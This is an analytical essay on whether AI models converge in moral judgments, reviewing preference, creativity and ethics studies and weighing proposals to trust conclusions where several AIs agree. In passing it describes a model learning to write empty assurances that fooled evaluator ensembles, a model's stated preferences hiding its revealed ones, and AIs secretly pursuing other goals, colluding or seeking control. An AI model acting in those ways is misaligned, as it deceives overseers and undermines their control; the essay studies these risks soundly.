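Models can also reveal values through many small choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models with 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, in both orders, and fitted a formula in which the probability of preferring x to y is

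Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value the model places on an outcome, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ is the normal curve. The researchers represented each model's preferences as a list of its 500 average values and measured how similar the lists were for each pair of models.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had much more similar lists. This pattern held across model families. In a separate test with 150 US policy proposals, most models' political preferences also clustered closely.

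Some of this convergence could come from better measurement. Mazeika and colleagues found that weaker models choose less consistently, which adds noise to their lists. Suppose the true preferences of two models correlate at 0.8. If half of the variation in each list is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.4, and if a tenth is noise, it will be 0.72. Measured similarity can therefore rise with capability even if the underlying preferences do not converge. The high similarity among the strongest models would still be real. Many of the 500 outcomes are not moral questions, so the result concerns preferences in general.

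### Comparison with people

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with human judgment. It used 500 short cases from ETHICS, a public set of moral questions. Three people from a group of five judged each case, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 judged the same cases. For three of the five types of case, the people and models also chose their reasons from a list that included harm, honesty and keeping a promise.

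When respondents could choose several reasons, the researchers measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of reasons both chose by the number at least one chose. If one person picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3.

| | Between leading models | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 91% | 88% | 88–89% |
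| Overlap in reasons, everyday wrongs | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Overlap in reasons, duties and excuses | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same reason, fairness | 76% | 73% | 65% |

The 88–89% figure compares each leading model with the majority of the people. The figures below it in the column also include smaller open models.

The leading models agreed on verdicts only slightly more often than people did, but their reasons for judging everyday wrongs overlapped much more than people's. When three models reach the same verdict for the same reasons, the shared reasons may not add support for it. People who judged the same cases often gave reasons that differed from the models' and from each other's, and the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

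Other comparisons suggest that models tend to differ from people in the same direction. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most models put more weight than the average US adult on values that liberals tend to emphasise, and less on those that conservatives emphasise. At every major company, the more capable models were further from the human average. However, models from different companies also differed systematically from one another, and the samples of questions and answers were small. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models matched people's quick, intuitive votes on 62% to 88% of 100 dilemmas, depending on the model.

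In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, professional philosophers split roughly into thirds among consequentialism (which judges actions by their results), deontology (which judges them by duties and rules) and virtue ethics (which starts from good character). Madur's models described at least 75% of their own verdicts as utilitarian, a form of consequentialism, or deontological, and seldom mentioned virtue ethics. The comparison is rough because the philosophers chose between general theories, while the models labelled individual verdicts.

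No study seems to have asked current models the philosophers' standard questions and compared the models' answers with the philosophers' answers. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) comes closest, with 30 philosophical statements, but it had a model impersonate each of 535 people from an earlier survey, so its results do not show how models answer by default.

### Open-ended answers

Moral reflection also requires coming up with options and considerations, which surveys with fixed answers do not test. *Artificial Hivemind* measured how similar models' answers are when the models can write freely. It gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to 25 models and collected 50 answers per model. It scored the similarity of the answers with an embedding model, which converts text into numbers that reflect its meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where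 1 is the maximum. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this reference is far too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The scores between different models are therefore at most moderately higher than different ideas would produce. Like the measures of shared exam errors, the result depends heavily on the null model.

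Some excess similarity remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs of answers that one model gave to the same request. But that comparison concerns one model repeating itself, so it is weaker evidence about agreement between companies' models. Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence of concentration across models. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People might choose a river about as often, since the metaphor is ancient, but neither paper has a usable human comparison.

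*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares how 102 people and seven models from different developers answered three creativity tests. The table shows the average distance between the answers of two models or two people. A higher number means the answers differed more.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List unusual uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Write a chain of words, each prompted by the last | 0.53 | 0.84 |
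| List ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's. The difference in variety was smaller when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses (0.71 for models and 0.85 for people), so writing style explains only part of the original difference. Strongly instructing the models to be creative raised the distance between them from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human figure. In another comparison, models from different developers were hardly more varied (0.445) than five Llama models (0.441).

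This similarity may be growing. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compares models released over three years. The average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the test of unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*.

None of these tests is about morality, but they suggest how a cross-check of moral reasoning could fail. If no model raises an important consideration, the models cannot disagree about it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that people and models raised about the same dilemmas and found a pattern of this kind. Those that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm or benefit, while those that only models raised were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. This was true of every model tested.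 The 100 cases were the ones, out of 500, where people seemed to have the most to add, so they do not show how often models miss something.

### Possible causes of the agreement

One explanation for this agreement, as for shared exam errors, is that models learn from the same human texts. Both *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this. The explanation fits textbook cases best. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), the models readily recognised famous dilemmas, named the relevant schools of philosophy and reasoned in broadly similar ways. They must have learned about these schools from human writing.

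Shared training text alone does not explain the agreement that Scherrer and colleagues found in ambiguous cases. The models in their second group were also trained on large collections of human text, but their preferences had little in common with those of GPT-4 and Claude. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favour different values, which also shows that pretraining at different companies can produce different values.

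Scherrer and colleagues instead suspect that preference training causes the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had used it on their models, while the open models in the second group had been trained only to follow instructions on academic tasks. But the models in the first group were probably also larger and more capable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training. Begin and colleagues isolated it, but showed only that it makes one model's repeated answers to factual questions more uniform. Preference training is therefore a plausible cause of agreement on contested moral questions, but the evidence is only indirect.

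Companies may also train their models to handle sensitive topics in similar ways. The four models that refused to help the mother die might have been following a general rule against assisting suicide, whatever they would have concluded about her case. The eight models in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* stressed that reasonable people can disagree and that they had no personal preferences, which sounds like wording learned in training. Such training can also hide differences between what a model says and what it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference when asked directly. No study seems to have compared models' moral verdicts with the companies' written policies, so the size of the training's effect is unknown.

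The most hopeful explanation for this agreement is that models have found good reasons that any careful thinker would accept. This would explain why agreement is high in clear cases, where people agree too, and why preferences converge as models become more capable. But more capable models have usually had more training on similar data, which could cause the same convergence. If good reasons were the main cause, we would also expect models to agree more when they reason before answering, but so far reasoning first has made little difference. In Machidon and colleagues' study, the models' reasons overlapped more with each other's than with people's, although people who label short cases may not be thinking very carefully either.

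These explanations are hard to separate because the shared texts include good arguments. A model can repeat a sound argument from those texts, just as it can repeat a popular but mistaken one.

### When models reconsider

Madur tested whether reasoning makes models agree more by asking the same five models the same questions with their reasoning modes turned up. On the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But on four of the 79 scenarios where the models had been unanimous, one model now disagreed. Across all the scenarios, the share of agreeing pairs rose only from about 90% to 91%.

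Even the increase on disputed scenarios is uncertain, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Some increase was also likely even if reasoning had no benefit, because Madur selected scenarios on which the models had disagreed. If a model's unusual answer was partly due to chance, asking again would often produce a more typical one.

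Reasoning changed the moral theories that models named to justify their verdicts more often than it changed the verdicts. Depending on the model, verdicts changed in 1% to 9% of scenarios and theories in 9% to 19%. But Claude reasoned only briefly, using an average of 33 tokens per question, or about a sentence or two, while Qwen used 2,639.

Discussion can move models in the same direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had six models judge dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others, first alone and then in groups of two or three. All six found the harm more acceptable in a group. Groups of people shift in a similar way, but apparently because they pay more attention to outcomes, whereas the models gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial. Comparing each model's answers before and after discussion would reveal such a shared shift, but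 not whether the answers improved.

In the debates about forum posts, much of the change in verdicts came from one side. In one pairing, Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2% of debates, while its partner did so in only 0.6%. A consensus reached this way mostly repeats the partner's first verdict, and pairing Gemini with a different model could have produced a different consensus.

No published experiment seems to have let models spend days reflecting on moral questions, seeking out objections and revising their premises, and then checked whether separate attempts reached the same conclusions. None seems to have tested whether long reflection brings together models that start from different moral views. Such models could probably be made, since *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes models fine-tuned towards utilitarianism, deontology and virtue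 ethics. Agreement among such models after long reflection could not come from their different fine-tuning, but it could still come from the texts they all learned from in pretraining.

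## Proposals to trust AI moral reflection where different AIs agree

Several writers have proposed acting on the results of long moral reflection by AIs where those results agree, although such reflection is untested. In the oldest of these proposals, one AI works out what many people would want and acts only where their wishes agree. More recent proposals compare the conclusions of several AIs.

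### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what goal people should give an AI far more capable than they are. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is what he would want if he knew better, and extrapolation is working that out. The AI would extrapolate what all people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

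Three quantities describe how far an extrapolated wish can be relied on:

- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can foresee.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

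Wishes are coherent when many people strongly share them, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A clear, strong wish of 10% of people can outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop them from destroying it.

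If spread and muddle are too high, the AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". In a clarification on LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky adds that where people's wishes could settle in several ways, the AI should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing between them.

Within days of writing the rules on coherence, Yudkowsky had doubts about them. Requiring broad agreement could make it too hard to replace a flawed starting design, so he made the rules optional. He intended the whole process only as a starting point that could rewrite itself.

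Another weakness of the proposal is that a single AI extrapolates the wishes of billions of people. If it wrongly believes that people who think for longer care less about fairness, it will make the same mistake about everyone. The extrapolated wishes will then agree closely, and their spread will be small because it reflects only the uncertainty that the AI recognises. A second AI that extrapolated the same people's wishes could expose the mistake, provided it did not make the same one.

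### Trusting several AIs where they converge

As a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote two essays that propose comparing AIs. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality and change their values in response to good arguments.

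Part of the case for these proposals is that a moral mistake could lose a great deal of value. Totalism holds that a population is better the more total wellbeing it contains. Critical-level theories count an extra happy life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. If the way to maximise total wellbeing is to create vast numbers of barely happy lives, totalism's best world could be actively bad according to a critical-level theory. The critical-level theory's best world might have only about 1% of the value that totalists think possible. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks capable AIs are more likely than people to settle it.

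Before handing most decisions to AIs, people would need strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals. The AIs would also need stable preferences, a willingness to revise their values, and a good record on less important decisions, such as running a company. Philosophers could judge whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. To stop one company from seizing power through its AI, governments could require the leading AIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan first.

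The companion essay discusses how to build such AIs. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, puts the odds that AIs could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. One method is an "escalating ladder":

1. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether the graders agree with their conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to make the AIs better at philosophy.
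3. The improved AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
4. Developers do this with several different AIs, and people trust the conclusions on which they converge.

The ladder relies on the idea that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many people can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work, even though they couldn't match it.

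Another plan, credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, is arguably the most promising, according to Bentham's Bulldog. Developers would train many superintelligent AIs to follow different rules of reasoning, or "epistemic constitutions". One AI might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might favour general principles. They might also differ in how they trade simplicity against fit with the data. Developers would then see which AIs do best on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask those AIs the questions whose answers nobody can check.

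Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, relies more on an AI's good record than on agreement between AIs. People would combine the views of several AIs with good records, hoping that the views they share are true. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests using several of these methods at once and trusting their results where they agree.

### How much agreement should raise confidence

The argument for trusting agreement needs four premises:

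- AIs that reason well enough to find the truth tend to converge on it.
- AIs that make mistakes tend to make different ones.
- The question has an answer that does not depend on the procedure used to find it.
- Nobody selected the AIs for approving the conclusion.

Bayes' theorem shows what agreement is worth. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If one AI gives an answer and a second AI independently reaches the same one, then

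odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the answer is right / chance of agreement if it is wrong)

Suppose people initially give the first AI's answer a 50% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 1. The second AI agrees 80% of the time when the answer is right and makes the same mistake 2% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.02, or 40, which raises confidence to 98%. If the second AI instead makes the same mistake 40% of the time, agreement only doubles the odds, and confidence rises to 67%.

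| Chance that the second AI agrees with a wrong answer | Confidence after agreement, starting from 50% | Confidence after agreement, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 82% |
| 10% | 89% | 47% |
| 40% | 67% | 18% |
| 80% | 50% | 10% |

A figure as low as 2% is realistic only for questions with many possible answers. On a yes/no question, such as whether it is ever right to create a suffering mind, two wrong AIs always agree. If the second AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the first AI's, it still agrees with a wrong answer 20% of the time, and agreement raises confidence in the first AI's answer from 50% to 80%.

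Consulting more AIs helps only if they add new evidence. If three AIs each independently double the odds that an answer is right, confidence in it rises from 50% to 89%. If two of them always give the same answer as the third, confidence rises only to 67%.

How often AIs agree doesn't determine how likely their shared answers are to be wrong. Suppose two AIs agree on 60% of moral questions, and the second agrees with 80% of the first one's right answers. The first AI could be right half the time, with the second repeating 40% of its mistakes (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6). Or the first could be right about 74% of the time, with the second repeating 2% of its mistakes. In the first case 67% of the agreed answers are right, and in the second 99% are. Telling the cases apart requires knowing which answers are wrong.

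The 80% figure is also unknown, but it usually matters less. If it were 40% or 100%, the odds would change by at most a factor of 2, whereas raising the chance of false agreement from 2% to 80% makes agreement 40 times weaker as evidence.

Zhou and Lin found with their panel of small judges that false agreement can vary greatly even between kinds of factual question. Measuring it on questions with known answers may therefore not show how common it is on moral questions.

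### Whether careful reasoners converge

Bentham's Bulldog compares ethics to biology. Someone good enough at biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and enough skill at philosophy may make certain moral theories equally clear. People also seem to know things they can't directly check, such as that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe. Evolution did not select people for being right about philosophy, but they gained some ability at it as a by-product of general intelligence, so AIs might too.

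The example of the stars gives only limited support, because people believe in them on the basis of well-tested physics, and moral theories have no comparable record of successful predictions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, in which case an AI that started from the wrong intuitions would stay wrong. Bentham's Bulldog also accepts that an ideal Kantian philosopher might be no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian.

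Philosophers often describe careful moral thinking as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated this process to see whether different thinkers would reach the same equilibrium. Each case in their model is a string of yes/no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features in which another case can differ and still fall under the principle. Agents have intuitions to accept or reject some of the cases. If an intuition conflicts with the principle, an agent can drop the intuition, move the central case, change the tolerance or postpone the decision.

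For example, suppose two agents have the central case YYYN and allow one difference. They then meet NYYY, which differs in two features, but both feel they should accept it. One agent moves its central case to NYYN and the other moves it to YYYY. Both principles now cover the new case, but if the next case is YYYY, the first agent will reject it and the second will accept it, even though neither has made a mistake.

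Ten agents that started with different principles reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Agents often diverged even when they started with the same principle, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to resolve things differently. They converged well only when they also considered the cases in the same order, ranked the features the same way and tended to resolve conflicts by the same method.

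These agents never exchange arguments or reconsider a verdict, and the model contains no moral truth for them to find. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that communication would bring the agents' views closer together. Still, the simulations show that careful reflection is not enough to make agents converge, even when they start from the same place. If several AIs converge, a likely explanation is that they share habits of reasoning, which they could share whether or not their conclusions are right.

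Convergence is also a poor measure of quality in the model. Agents that mostly changed their tolerance agreed more than agents that mostly changed their central case, partly because they had fewer possible endpoints. Yet some of them ended with a principle so strict that it accepted no cases.

If the truth is hard to find and a popular mistake is easy to make, agreement between AIs can be evidence that their answer is wrong. Suppose a second AI agrees with 20% of the first AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Agreement then lowers the probability that an answer is right from 50% to 33%.

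### Whether mistaken AIs would make different mistakes

The evidence on current models counts against this premise. Kohli's nine AI judges amounted to about two independent votes, and leading models already give the same verdict on most moral dilemmas, whether or not it is right. If developers in a slave-owning society had trained several AIs on that society's books, the AIs might well have agreed that slavery was acceptable. Yudkowsky raises the same worry about the present, asking which of today's ordinary practices will horrify later generations.

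Bentham's Bulldog replies that superintelligent AIs should lack many human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. That would make them more accurate but would not make their remaining mistakes independent. Among today's models, more accurate ones tend to make more similar mistakes.

Shulman's plan offers a better reply because it changes how the AIs reason. An AI that gives little weight to vivid intuitions about single cases may avoid mistakes that come from trusting them, though it may make others by applying general principles too rigidly. If it reaches the same conclusion as an AI that relies on case intuitions, misplaced trust in those intuitions becomes a less likely explanation for the agreement. Different development methods can have the same effect in Littlewood and Miller's model of software failures. If different rules of reasoning reduced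 false agreement from 40% to 10%, agreement would raise confidence from 50% to 89% instead of 67%.

It is unknown how much different rules for moral reflection would reduce the errors that AIs share. AIs with different rules could still start from the same pretrained model or learn from the same texts. If those texts leave out an important moral consideration, changing how much weight the AIs give to intuitions won't necessarily restore it. Selection could also remove much of the diversity. If developers train AIs on 100 sets of rules and keep the five that do best at mathematics and forecasting, those five may do well because they reason in similar ways.

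Checkable questions may also fail to identify the right rules. Two AIs that differed only in how much weight they give to intuitions about moral cases would produce the same proofs and forecasts, and so get the same score. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning may work differently in areas where nobody can check the answers. Adding philosophical questions whose answers people feel sure about would help, but it would also reward AIs for sharing people's mistakes.

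If AIs with equally good records disagreed on a moral question, people would learn that those records do not settle it. Agreement would be more convincing if developers had searched for rules that score just as well but lead to a different moral conclusion, and had found none. Like Detectron's search for classifiers that disagree, this search would still miss errors in the score itself or errors common to everything the AIs learned from.

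### Whether the question has an independent answer

A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) illustrates this premise with arithmetic. Someone spends a century looking for the prime factors of an enormous number and finds only 2 and 7. The number has other factors whether or not the search finds them, and anyone can check a proposed factor by division. The commenter thinks a person's true values could similarly differ from the result of a reflection process the person endorses.

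Another commenter sees an important difference. On some views, something is valuable because a person would value it after the right kind of reflection. The result of that reflection is then more than evidence of what the person should value, since there is no separate correct answer that it could differ from.

Views of this kind need to specify which reflection procedure counts. Giving a person all the relevant information might turn them into someone whose values their present self would find incomprehensible. Reading the same books in a different order might lead them to different values. People could let their ideal selves choose the procedure, but they would first need a procedure for working out what those ideal selves are like. Two AIs that follow the same procedure can check each other's work, but their agreement doesn't show that the procedure was the right one.

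Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to cope with this possibility. If moral truth depends on what people would care about under certain conditions, AIs may discover it more easily because it is a fact about people. If there are no moral facts, AIs could seek a compromise between the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if 50% of people would become totalists after such reflection, 30% would give no weight to creating extra happy people, and 20% would accept a critical-level theory, the AIs would act as if those views held 50%, 30% and 20% of the seats in a parliament.

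This gives the AIs a factual question, but nobody can observe what people would believe after ideal reflection. The answer also depends on which kind of reflection counts as ideal. Two AIs could agree on the 50–30–20 split because they made the same mistake about human psychology.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. He wants them to reason in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, even if those ways are particular to humans. On this view, whether AIs reason in these ways matters more than whether they agree. Several AIs could agree on how to extend concepts such as honesty or harm to new situations, but do so in a way that people would reject if they understood it.

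### Whether the AIs were selected for approving

In the escalating ladder, each generation of AIs learns to reason in ways that the previous generation rates highly. If the original philosophers are too impressed by elegant theories, the first AIs may learn to produce them and then reward the next generation for doing the same. Several ladders that start with the same philosophers could converge because of this shared taste. Similarly, a model trained against an ensemble of evaluators learned to write empty assurances that most of them accepted.

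Asking graders to judge competence rather than whether they agree reduces this problem, but they can't always separate the two. Bentham's Bulldog notes that a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, is itself evidence of bad reasoning. A philosopher who finds utilitarianism almost as absurd may mark down utilitarian arguments even while sincerely trying to judge only their quality.

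Requiring AIs to agree before they receive power adds another kind of selection, because companies could adjust their AIs, or keep rewriting a plan, until every AI approved. If each version of a bad plan independently had a 2% chance of unanimous approval, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 100 versions passed. Fixing the AIs and the plan in advance would prevent this, but then people could not improve the plan in response to the AIs' objections.

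Using AIs to judge other AIs also leads to a regress, since the judges need judging too. The outcome depends on whether each generation of AIs corrects more errors than it adds. An error that grows by 10% per generation will be about 2.6 times as large after ten generations, while one that shrinks by 10% will be about a third of its original size. Without an answer key, people may be unable to tell which is happening, and two series of AIs that drift in the same direction will continue to agree. People may also come to trust an early AI so much that they accept its recommendations about which later AIs to trust.

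### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, argues that philosophical difficulty makes a good future much harder to reach. Dai, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), lists five ways to deal with it:

- Solve the important philosophical problems in advance and give AIs the answers.
- Understand philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into AIs.
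- Have AIs learn philosophical reasoning from people, or simulate people to solve the problems.
- Halt technological progress after developing AI but before settling space, and reflect for thousands or millions of years.
- Build AIs that accept correction from their users and protect those who care about philosophy until someone solves the problems.

Dai thinks each of them is likely to go wrong. The escalating ladder is closest to the third, because its AIs learn what good philosophy is from human graders. It therefore depends heavily on how well people can recognise good philosophy, especially when an argument is more sophisticated than any they could produce.

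Dai uses "metaphilosophy" to mean an understanding of philosophical reasoning, which would let an AI distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. In mathematics, where reasoning is better understood, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to ask how many mathematicians find it convincing. Philosophy has no comparable test, so agreement seems an attractive substitute. But an argument that wrongly persuades one AI may also persuade others that learned from similar material. If the AIs read each other's arguments before answering, their agreement may mainly show that one of those arguments was persuasive.

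One commenter replies that an AI that accepts correction could help people develop metaphilosophy. Dai answers that metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem, so an AI that is poor at philosophy will provide limited help. Another commenter objects that a list of known routes may only reflect a lack of imagination. Dai accepts that there may be other routes, but thinks that every plausible approach found so far looks hard, and takes this as evidence of real difficulty.

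In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that humans can't safely build or oversee very powerful AI because they are bad at philosophy, overestimate their ability at it, and easily fall for plausible but mistaken arguments. Dai would delay such AI for a long process of correcting these flaws, which might not succeed, and rejects the idea that people mainly need more time to think or aligned AIs to think for them. The philosopher Toby Ord largely agrees but is more optimistic, because people have made great moral progress over the last three thousand years, often under difficult conditions.

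Another commenter suggests that this progress came from many people with different blind spots who could point out each other's errors. If people leave much of their thinking to AIs, a few very productive systems with uniform views could dominate the discussion. Relying on agreement between AIs could then weaken the human disagreement that might have exposed a shared error.

Bentham's Bulldog's main reply to such worries is that AIs only need to make better decisions than people. People may ignore sound moral advice, for example about the suffering of wild animals or digital minds, if following it would be inconvenient or strange. Acting on a conclusion with a 67% chance of being right could therefore be better than what people would otherwise do.

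That may be a good reason to give AIs more influence, but it is a separate argument from the one about agreement. It also depends on whether people could instead wait, limit the decision to a small area or choose something they can undo. Bentham's Bulldog supports some of these precautions, including a legal process that would let people take back control if they hand it over early.

### What disagreement between AIs would mean

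If two AIs give incompatible answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Moral disagreement can also arise because the AIs started from different values or because the question has no single answer. For example, two AIs might disagree about whether to create many moderately happy people or fewer very happy ones. One AI may have miscalculated how happy the people would be. Or both may have the facts right but give different weight to total and average wellbeing. Or careful reflection from the same values may lead to either answer, as it did for the simulated agents that changed their principles in different ways.

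People could investigate why AIs disagree. If the disagreement disappears after one AI corrects a factual mistake, the likely cause was error. If each AI can reach the other's answer by reasoning from the other's starting values, they probably disagree because those values differ. If copies of one AI reach different answers after reading the same arguments in a different order, the result depends on the path that reflection takes. This could mean either that there is no single answer or that the AI is easily swayed by whatever it reads first.

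Philosophers disagree about what a lasting failure to converge would show. Baumgaertner and Lassiter quote Kelly and McGrath, who describe the view that rational inquirers who follow a good method perfectly should eventually converge. On this view, divergence counts against the method. Michael Smith, by contrast, seems to treat convergence among rational inquirers as a condition for moral realism to be true, so persistent divergence would count against the existence of objective moral truths. The same divergence can't support both conclusions, because if there is no single truth to find, failing to find one isn't a flaw in the method.

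A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that a person's values could develop in several legitimate ways, though some outcomes would still be wrong. On this view, good reflection should lead people to reject slavery and keep them from joining cults, but exactly how libertarian they become may not matter. AIs could therefore disagree about the best future while agreeing that some futures are unacceptable. Yudkowsky's proposal makes use of this by requiring less agreement to rule something out than to pursue it.

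### Agreement as a safeguard against narrow interests

Requiring AIs to agree can also guard against a company building an AI that appears to reason impartially but favours the company. Bentham's Bulldog gave this reason for consulting several companies' AIs. If other companies' AIs must approve that AI's plans, they can block a plan that benefits only its maker. Yudkowsky similarly did not want the programmers' wishes to count for more than anyone else's.

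This safeguard works even if the AIs make many of the same mistakes, as long as their interests differ. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of building an AI that would approve a plan to give one company control. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three AIs approve it is 0.1%. If all three AIs also wrongly believe that digital minds cannot suffer, the safeguard could still stop one company from taking power, but it would not stop the AIs from agreeing on a future in which digital minds suffer on a huge scale.

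Narrow interests are also easier to detect than shared moral errors. People can often tell from a plan which company would gain money or power, but a mistaken view about digital minds may benefit nobody in particular. Bentham's Bulldog also proposes that independent human and AI investigators check for collusion.

The safeguard would fail if the companies agreed to divide the benefits. It would also offer little protection against interests that all the companies share, such as avoiding regulation, or that the AIs share, such as gaining more control. Requiring unanimity also makes it harder to approve good plans. If each of three AIs independently approves a good plan 90% of the time, all three approve it only 73% of the time. A company could also use its AI's veto to demand concessions. Choosing AIs whose owners have opposing interests would help prevent power grabs, but finding moral errors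 calls for AIs that learned and reason differently, and rival companies' AIs may have learned and reason in similar ways.
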